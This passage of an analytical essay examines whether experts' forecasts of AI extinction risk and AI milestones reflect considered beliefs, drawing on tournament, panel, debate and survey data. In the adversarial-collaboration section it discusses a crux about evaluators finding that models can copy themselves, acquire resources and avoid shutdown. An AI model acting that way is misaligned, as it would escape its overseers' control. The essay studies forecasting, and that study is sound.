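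The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The organisers suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their own view when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. If so, tournaments do less to restrain this bias over the long periods that ESPAI's extinction questions cover.

### Why 3% and 5% are hard to compare

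The AI experts' median of 3% looks like modest support for ESPAI's 5%, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions:

| | ESPAI (2023) | XPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Authors from leading AI venues, invited to a survey on AI progress | 29 AI experts who joined a tournament on existential risk |
| Outcome | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Extinction or fewer than 5,000 survivors |
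| Time limit | None, or 100 years | 2100 |
| Assumes human-level AI | On the general item only | No |

Some of these differences should affect the results in opposite directions. ESPAI's figure should be higher because it includes disempowerment and, in most versions, has no time limit. But the tournament attracted experts who were already interested in existential risk. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk in the previous year. Because the two samples are so different, the similarity between their figures could easily be a coincidence.

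A survey after the tournament shows how much the forecasts depend on the time horizon and on assumptions about AI. It asked for the probability of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the AI experts' were 6% and 7%. The 2200 medians differ by a factor of a little over two, compared with eight in the tournament, and fall on either side of ESPAI's 5%.

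Hadshar says superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from AI when they assumed AGI, from 0.225% to 1% among those who took the later survey. Some or all of that increase may come from the question's wording, however. The later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median in the tournament for extinction by 2100 from all causes was already 1%.

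### A panel that answers every month

FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, added people from *TIME*'s lists of influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others. The first report covers 339 experts, 76 of them in computer science, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

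Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the four lists, or 7%, had completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the observable characteristics of the people they had set out to study, and their main conclusions did not change. But reweighting can't correct for differences they did not observe, such as a possible stronger interest in AI risk among those who took part.

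LEAP pays respondents for accuracy on questions whose answers will be known soon enough, and it gives them exact rules for how those answers will be decided. Respondents also write rationales, which averaged 92 words among experts in the first three waves. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. With 18 questions over three waves, that is about seven minutes per question, compared with less than 48 seconds per number in ESPAI.

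FRI gives respondents background information and past figures, which can influence their answers. When it asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it showed respondents a current figure of 2%. A later version of the source implied about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% might have been higher if respondents had seen the newer figure, and paying them for accuracy would not have revealed that the old figure was too low.

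LEAP's closest equivalent to ESPAI's HLMI question appeared in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

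Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so experts' even odds fall in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. That is later than the 2047 date for HLMI in ESPAI's 2023 survey, although HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. It is much earlier than ESPAI's 2116 date for full automation of labor, even though LEAP also asked about occupations. LEAP excluded physical work and set a 90% threshold, which may explain why its respondents did not picture the last few jobs that seem to have made ESPAI's full automation dates so late.

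The closest result on risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Neither number estimates the chance of extinction, so we can't use them to check ESPAI's 5%.

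XPT used the same threshold, and its AI experts gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts were therefore less worried even when assuming rapid progress, the scenario that should worry them most. LEAP recruited from a broader range of professions and was not presented as a project on existential risk, which may account for much of the difference. The two groups also answered almost four years apart.

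LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can test whether each person's forecasts are stable in a way that ESPAI can't. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' mean rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. Among participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

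AI advanced quickly between the two surveys, so a rise is reasonable. The 11% who moved sharply in the other direction are harder to explain. Some may have had good reasons, but people without a settled view would also be expected to move in both directions. The 74% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a single level separates credit cards from electricity.

### The dispute over "rapid" progress

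LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030, which FRI called slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario, compared with 28% for the slow one.

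Instead of asking for those probabilities, FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Within days of the report's release, a critic objected to the question in an online post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and soon added that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

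The 23% could come from people with very different beliefs. Let q be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share they expect to choose it if it isn't. They should expect an average share of qa + (1 − q)b. Someone with q = 10%, a = 95% and b = 15% should answer 23%. So should someone with q = 33%, a = 60% and b = 5%, after rounding.

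Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, someone who thinks a volcano is 51% likely to erupt should predict that 51% of specialists will say it did, even if the specialists are certain to agree. That figure is the average of the two possible shares, 0% and 100%, weighted by their probabilities. The critic's post goes too far in arguing that the person should predict 100%. FRI's question would therefore recover people's probabilities if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, and if they understood the scoring. Neither condition is likely to hold for three loosely defined scenarios that took several pages to describe.

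One of the report's authors defended the design in the discussion below the post, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has come true, but FRI can count the panel's votes and pay respondents accordingly. The author also argued that a crowd's judgment can stand in for the truth, which is the idea behind reciprocal scoring. By December 2, 2025, FRI had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

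The correction fixed the description, but we still can't tell which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading the question, and others probably made the same mistake and gave their own probability of rapid progress. If FRI's researchers could confuse the two when writing up the results, a respondent could easily do so partway through a long survey. FRI also dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people misinterpreted it.

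The critic originally objected to the choice of scenarios. In the slow one, AI can already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. No scenario described a world in which progress nearly stops, and the critic suspected that calling so much progress "slow" would make people expect more. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both could be right about how individuals read it. To find out whether the labels moved the forecasts, a survey would have to give randomly chosen people a different set of scenarios.

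### Whether incentives remove wording effects

Payment probably reduces carelessness, because it gives people a reason to read the definition and check their arithmetic, but it doesn't make an ambiguous question clearer. LEAP's respondents had money at stake, several minutes per question and written rules, and some still answered a different question from the one asked.

Paying people according to what happens can, in principle, correct a wording effect over time. If one description of an event makes people say 10% and another makes them say 5%, forecasters can see which answer was closer from how often similar events happen, and they can learn from their losses. The economists who got rid of preference reversals needed this sort of repetition and feedback, and LEAP may provide some of it as its short-term questions resolve.

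Reciprocal scoring offers no such correction, because it rewards people for predicting other people's answers, including any mistakes they share. ESPAI's median rose from 5% to 10% when the question mentioned loss of control. A forecaster who expected another team to react similarly would earn the most by predicting 10% for that wording and 5% for the other, even though this breaks the rules of probability. The same would apply to the huge gap FRI found between the public's answers in percentages and in odds. An incentive can therefore make people think harder about extinction without removing a wording effect they share, since nobody can pay on the outcome itself.

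No study has yet varied payment and wording together among AI researchers. FRI says it is testing framing effects within LEAP, which would show how much wording affects the answers of people who already have an incentive to be accurate. To find out whether the incentive itself helps, FRI would also need to pay some panelists a flat fee. If the gap between answers to different wordings were just as large among those paid for accuracy, carelessness could not be the main reason for ESPAI's inconsistent answers.

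## Whether debate and new arguments change the estimates

Another way to test an estimate is to present the researcher who gave it with arguments. Someone who typed 5% without having considered the subject should change their estimate easily, because the first good argument they meet will probably be new to them, while someone who weighed the main arguments years ago should change theirs less on hearing them again.

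People with coherent beliefs can't expect a new argument to move their estimate in a particular direction. Suppose a researcher thinks that reading a book on AI risk is equally likely to raise their estimate to 8% or lower it to 2%. Their estimate before reading should be the average, 5%. If they were certain that the book would leave them at 8%, they should say 8% already. So when nearly everyone who hears a well-known argument moves the same way, they probably hadn't taken it into account when they first answered.

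### A debate between opposed camps

Karger and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts in XPT did not materially change each other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. FRI responded with the most intensive test so far. In April and May 2023, it brought 22 people together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

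Half the participants were "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The "concerned" half were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

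FRI paid participants by the hour for eight weeks. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two had to summarize each other's views before looking for evidence that might settle their disagreement.

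They forecast the chance that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than ESPAI's because it leaves out a future in which billions of people survive but are disempowered.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
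|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians differed by a factor of 250 at the start and about 170 at the end. Most of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited the much stronger response to AI from governments and the public since the release of GPT-4 that spring, and one of them went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to AI taking control without causing a catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who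 corrected a typing error.

The debate itself therefore seems to have changed few minds. But one of the three who cited policy, who lowered their estimate from 21% to 18%, explained that the original figure had not really included regulation. Even someone FRI had picked for their knowledge of AI risk could leave out a major consideration until a project like this gave them a reason to think about it.

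Stability over so many hours suggests most participants held considered beliefs, but FRI had recruited people with firm views they could defend. ESPAI's median of 5% falls between the cut-offs of 1% and 10%, so a typical ESPAI respondent would not have fitted either camp. The collaboration provides very little evidence about whether such a person's estimate would change after 80 hours of argument.

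### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem. In a final survey, participants named the best three arguments for each side, and their summaries of the other camp's arguments mostly matched that camp's own. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though some complained that it had misunderstood their arguments.

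A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the case for concern left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics had made the opposite argument themselves, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Both arguments multiply a series of probabilities, but they start from different assumptions about what happens if nobody does anything unusual. A person's choice between those assumptions may determine much of their estimate before they consider any detailed argument.

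More time might not have led to agreement. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger told Rodriguez he had seen no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000. The lack of clear conversions is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

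### Evidence that might change their minds

Participants and FRI staff also came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Most were about whether something would happen by 2030. Participants forecast the answers to 33 of them, taking about ten minutes each, and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

The crux that would do most to bring the camps together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants under the aliases Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

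| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael's numbers fit the rule that today's estimate is the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities, since 31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4% = 22.9%. This isn't evidence that Yael's beliefs are coherent, because FRI asked for the first three numbers and calculated the fourth from them.

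The gap between Blake and Yael would grow from 22.7 points to about 30 if evaluators found the abilities, and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. Combining the two forecasts for the crux gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find them, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best available evidence would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, estimate the reduction at about 5%.

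This doesn't necessarily mean the participants were dogmatic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a larger chance would already put today's estimate above 0.1%. The median skeptic said a positive finding would raise their estimate to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding. Someone willing to raise their estimate tenfold in response to a specific event seems more reflective than stubborn.

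Participants also answered nearly the same METR question twice, first quickly and then at length, which happened to test how stable their answers were. The concerned group's median probability that evaluators would find the abilities fell from 40% to 25%. The skeptics' median stayed at 1%, but the risk of catastrophe they would assign after a positive finding rose from 0.25% to 1%. The wording changed slightly, and in groups this small one or two people can shift a median. Still, participants' views on what would make AI dangerous seem to have been less settled than their overall estimates. Yael admitted to being "really confused" about what a positive finding would mean.

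Each camp would also change its estimates if its own peers did. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, but the median skeptic would not respond to this at all. The median skeptic would go up to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of important new information, although a wish to conform could have the same effect. Either way, the estimates partly reflect beliefs about whom to trust. ESPAI respondents, most of whom have spent far less time on the subject, may rely on their colleagues even more.

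### Deeper disagreements

The camps agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that within a thousand years AI will cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

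The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median probability for one of those outcomes before 2100 was 35%, while the skeptics' was 7.6%. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that only humans can do, slow progress in robotics, or a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

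Under the wider definition, the estimates differ by a factor of less than five, rather than more than a hundred. ESPAI's general item has no deadline and covers anything "extremely bad", so some of these skeptics might have given it a number well above 0.12%. A person can have a considered belief about AI and still give very different answers depending on which disasters count and what the deadline is.

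Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations.

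One reader of FRI's summary suggested that the concerned group may have relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against them. The reply has some merit, but those forecasters earned their records mostly on questions settled within a year or two, and may be less reliable about events with no precedent.

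### Interviews with machine-learning researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed a more typical group of 97 researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, a page on the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people with submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. ESPAI's 2022 survey also drew on authors from the 2021 conferences, so the interviews covered nearly the same population.

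*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* presents the first eleven of Gates's interviews, which were paid Zoom conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates set out reasons to worry about the long-term risks of AI and asked the researchers what they thought. The topics included the alignment problem and instrumental convergence. For many researchers, this was probably a longer discussion of the subject than a 15-minute survey could prompt.

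When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a large share for a single conversation, and it is consistent with many researchers not having fully considered these arguments before. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT was released, so the release can't explain the effect.

The 51% is hard to translate into probabilities, though. A "lasting effect" could mean that someone's estimate of the risk went from 1% to 20%, that they now take the alignment problem more seriously without expecting a disaster, or that hearing the arguments convinced them there was little to worry about. The other 49% are just as hard to interpret. Some may have already known the arguments, some may have rejected them after real thought, and some may have forgotten the conversation.

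Politeness may also have raised the figure. Gates recommended the transcripts to people interested in outreach to AI researchers, and the team's announcement of its *AI Risk Discussions* website describes a guide that pairs interviewees' common views with counterarguments. Interviewees could probably tell which side the interviewer was on. The invitations did not mention AI safety, so interest in the subject should have had less effect on who took part, but Gates acknowledged in an online discussion that very few people replied and that this biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may be more willing to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered.

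### A public audience before and after a talk

There appears to be no randomized experiment on whether arguments about extinction change AI experts' estimates. The closest recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed members of the public at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

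People at the event answered a version of ESPAI's broad question in which they were asked to assume that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges instead of filling in an empty box. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

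| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if familiarity makes beliefs more settled. The groups had similar estimates before the event, so newcomers did not have more room to rise. All nine people in the "a little" group who changed their answer raised it, which suggests that their first answers had not taken the arguments into account.

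This evidence is weak. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its mean estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that researchers gave to ESPAI's original question. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot or changed their minds may have decided that they had known little before, which would create some of the pattern in the table. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so someone could go from 41% to 59% and count as unchanged. Ten people called themselves experts, and only two of them changed range.

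Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, and interpret this as genuine updating. But listeners who simply trusted an authoritative speaker would also leave with a higher estimate and more confidence in it. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please the speaker but don't remove it.

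At Harvard, the people most familiar with the arguments began with estimates similar to the newcomers'. This complicates one reading of ESPAI's results, that thinking about AI makes people more worried. If exposure to the arguments usually caused a lasting increase, the most familiar people should have arrived with higher estimates. The increase may fade after a talk, or later reading may include more counterarguments. Newcomers who attend such an event may also be unusually worried to begin with.

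### How to tell learning from deference and reflection from stubbornness

An experiment with AI researchers could separate these explanations. Each researcher would give an estimate, read a randomly assigned text, and estimate again. The text would be an argument for high risk, an argument for low risk, both arguments, or something on an unrelated subject. If estimates rose after the argument for high risk and fell after the argument for low risk, the first answers were probably not well considered. Half of those given both arguments would read them in reverse order. The order should make little difference to the estimates of people who weigh the arguments, but it will change the estimates of people who rely on whatever came to mind last.

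Putting a famous researcher's name on some copies of each text and leaving the others anonymous could show whether respondents defer to reputation. Someone with no known position should collect the answers, to reduce respondents' wish to please, and should survey them again a few months later. People who had learned something should still be able to explain why they changed their estimates, while those who had merely gone along with the text would probably return to their earlier ones.

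Stubborn people are harder to identify because, like reflective ones, they keep the same estimate. The adversarial collaboration suggests two checks: asking people to state the best opposing argument fairly, and asking them to name an event that would change their estimate. Neither check rules out motives that people don't admit to. One commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that AI safety researchers have a lot to lose by deciding the risk is small, since their work would matter much less. Superforecasters have less at stake, though some may be reluctant to abandon a cautious approach that has served them well.

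ESPAI's anonymized 2023 responses may already contain a small version of the experiment. Some respondents read Stuart Russell's argument about the dangers of badly specified goals before answering the extinction questions, and others did not. If AI Impacts decided at random who saw the argument, comparing the two groups' answers would show whether reading it changed them. A few sentences read minutes earlier might have only a small or brief effect, but the comparison would involve the same researchers whose answers produced the 5% median that people quote.

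## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Grace and colleagues published the results of the 2016 survey in 2017. They noted that respondents had expected AI to reach many of the milestones within ten years, and that the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts are. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. The outcomes can't show directly whether the answers were considered beliefs, because guesses can average out to an accurate forecast, and people who thought hard about the question can all make the same mistake.

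### How careless guesses can average out

Suppose AI will reach some milestone in 30 years. A hundred people guess carelessly, and each misses by about 10 years in a random direction. Another hundred study the question. Their answers differ by only about 2 years, but they all extrapolate a trend that puts the milestone 5 years too late.

The typical error of a group's average is √(b² + σ²/n), where b is the error everyone shares, σ is the typical size of each person's own error and n is the number of people. This is √(0 + 100/100) = 1 year for the careless group and √(25 + 4/100), or about 5 years, for the careful group. But a single careful person is much more reliable than a single careless one, with a typical error of √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 years, compared with 10 years.

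The careless group does this well only if its errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because people have read the same news, the typical error of the average rises from 1 year to 3.3 years, and adding more people hardly reduces it. ESPAI respondents share some errors, since half of them get a question format that tends to produce later dates.

Some mistakes are evidence of how people reached their answers. Respondents who say AI will need several more years to do something it has already done probably haven't followed the subject.

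### A check of the early forecasts in 2023

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using the median date by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached. He judged the forecasts "just right" overall, with six milestones arriving earlier than expected and six later. Respondents had given 2023 as the date when AI would write a good high-school history essay, which is when he thought it happened.

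The balance between early and late depended on when he checked. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median answer in 2016 was exactly ten years, which meant 2026. All six early arrivals were among these 15, and the other nine could not yet count as late. His table has eight late milestones on a strict reading, not six, though three of them missed by a year or less.

Alexander then graded the 2022 survey, which asked about the same milestones, and thought much less of it. Nine had already happened, all earlier than forecast. None could have been late, because the earliest forecast date was 2024. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early. (The counts are approximate, because Alexander marks two milestones as achieved when he grades the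 2016 survey but not when he grades the 2022 one.)

AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when respondents answered. An AI called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, and Alexander's three judges agreed that it was good enough to win the World Series of Poker. The median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI could already do, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander tested this idea with five milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT reached a few months after the survey. Nobody had reached these when the survey was taken, so the questions should not have seemed strange, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years.

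Respondents seem to have relied on a few round numbers. In the 2022 survey, 22 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly five or ten years away. The median forecast was 2027 for winning at poker, folding laundry and matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, although AI had already won at poker.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible task. If so, they would have given the same number in 2016 and 2022, and the forecast dates would have been six years later in the second survey. If they had a particular date in mind, the dates would have stayed the same. The median change was three years.

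That result is ambiguous, because different people answered each time and slow progress would justify moving some dates later. But slow progress can't justify predicting that AI will take five years to do something it had already done three years earlier. Such answers suggest that many respondents had no considered belief about tasks outside their own subfield. They are weaker evidence about respondents' beliefs on the tasks they worked on themselves.

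### Milestones that can be judged by December 2026

The table covers eight milestones, chosen to include mathematics, software, language, games and robotics. The dates for the 2016 and 2023 surveys come from the published forecasts, which combine both question formats. The dates for the 2022 survey are the medians in Alexander's table.

| Milestone | Survey's wording | Date for an even chance (survey year) | Reached? |
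|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Yes, by November 2025 |
| Long-unsolved problem | Given "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", "solve one without more input from humans" | 2050 (2023) | Probably, by October 2026 |
| Publishable theorems | "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for today's leading journals, and come up with the theorems as well | 2059 (2016), 2037 (2022), 2045 (2023) | Partly |
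| Fine-tuning a language model | From a one-sentence description, "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans", and improve its score on a predetermined benchmark | By 2028 (2023) | Yes, by early 2026 |
| Security flaw | From a one-sentence description and with no more human input, "find and patch a security flaw" in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | By 2033 (2023) | Very probably, by August 2025 |
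| Laundry | Fold laundry "as well and as fast as" the median human employee of a clothing store | 2022 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Unsettled |
| History essay | Write a high-school history essay "that would receive high grades" and that plagiarism detectors would not flag | 2026 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Yes, by 2023 |
| Poker | "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2020 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Yes, in 2019 |

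The survey's definition of feasibility allows up to a year for development, so a public success may come months after a milestone counts as reached. If no laboratory has attempted a milestone, the lack of a public success is weak evidence that it isn't feasible.

The Putnam forecast from 2016 was about 25 years too late. In November 2025, a little over nine years after the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90.

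Zhang and colleagues list the answers of 18 people who estimated the Putnam date in years in 2016. Their median estimate for an even chance was 35 years. The answers ranged from 5 to 1,000 years, and only about a quarter were 11 years or less. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the median is roughly 11 to 65 years, so part of the drop from 2050 to 2027 in the next survey may be chance.

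The software milestones also came early. In August 2025, autonomous systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA. They found 18 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and produced 11 patches for such flaws. Their developers had built them for this task, which the survey's definition allows. PostTrainBench tests fine-tuning by giving AI agents a small open model, a benchmark and ten hours on one chip. The best agents clearly raised the model's scores, but not to the level professional developers reach.

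The laundry forecast is harder to judge. Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations, but the survey's standard is folding as fast and as well as a typical shop worker, and a demonstration on selected garments doesn't establish that robots can do this. If they still can't, the 2016 forecast is already more than four years too early.

### Mathematics "without more input from humans"

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the 2023 survey gave as examples. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments.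 *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

However, the proof does not meet the survey's condition. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, says he steered the search himself, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

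Other results from autumn 2026 come closer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through the proof. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of AI proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

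A single prompt is close to what the survey describes, and the machine has to solve only one problem on the survey's list. People may disagree about which of the solved problems are famous enough to count, but AI has probably reached this milestone, about 24 years before the forecast date. Respondents had expected HLMI to arrive three years before this milestone, but machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

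VentureBeat gives the 2023 forecast for the milestone on publishable theorems as 22 years. To reach the milestone, a machine must decide for itself what to prove, rather than start from the written statement of a famous open problem, and its results must be publishable. Landymore reports that Alpöge's argument would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, which no journal could print. AI can clearly prove important theorems, but that doesn't show that it routinely chooses and writes up publishable ones.

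### Whether the errors run in one direction

Respondents mostly expected progress in language, programming and mathematics to come later than it did, and progress in some games and robotics to come sooner. In 2016 they were 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023. Alexander found that it still hadn't, though this may be because laboratories lost interest in the game.

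They also misjudged the order of events. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel around 2030, 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematics problem, but AI has already solved such a problem.

Many of the errors about language and mathematics have a common cause, so they are not independent. Large language models turned out to be useful for essays, factual questions, code and proofs, so a researcher who underestimated them would have given dates that were too late for all of these. If most researchers underestimated them, averaging the answers could not remove the error. A group can make this mistake after careful thought, so the late dates are weaker evidence of carelessness than the forecasts for things that had already happened.

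Neither date format has a clear advantage. The 2016 essay forecast that impressed Alexander came only from people who answered in years. The published forecast, which combined both formats, was 2026. For ten milestones that he counted as achieved, the published dates and the medians from answers in years both missed by an average of 2.8 years. Nine of the published dates were at least half a year too late, compared with six of the medians.

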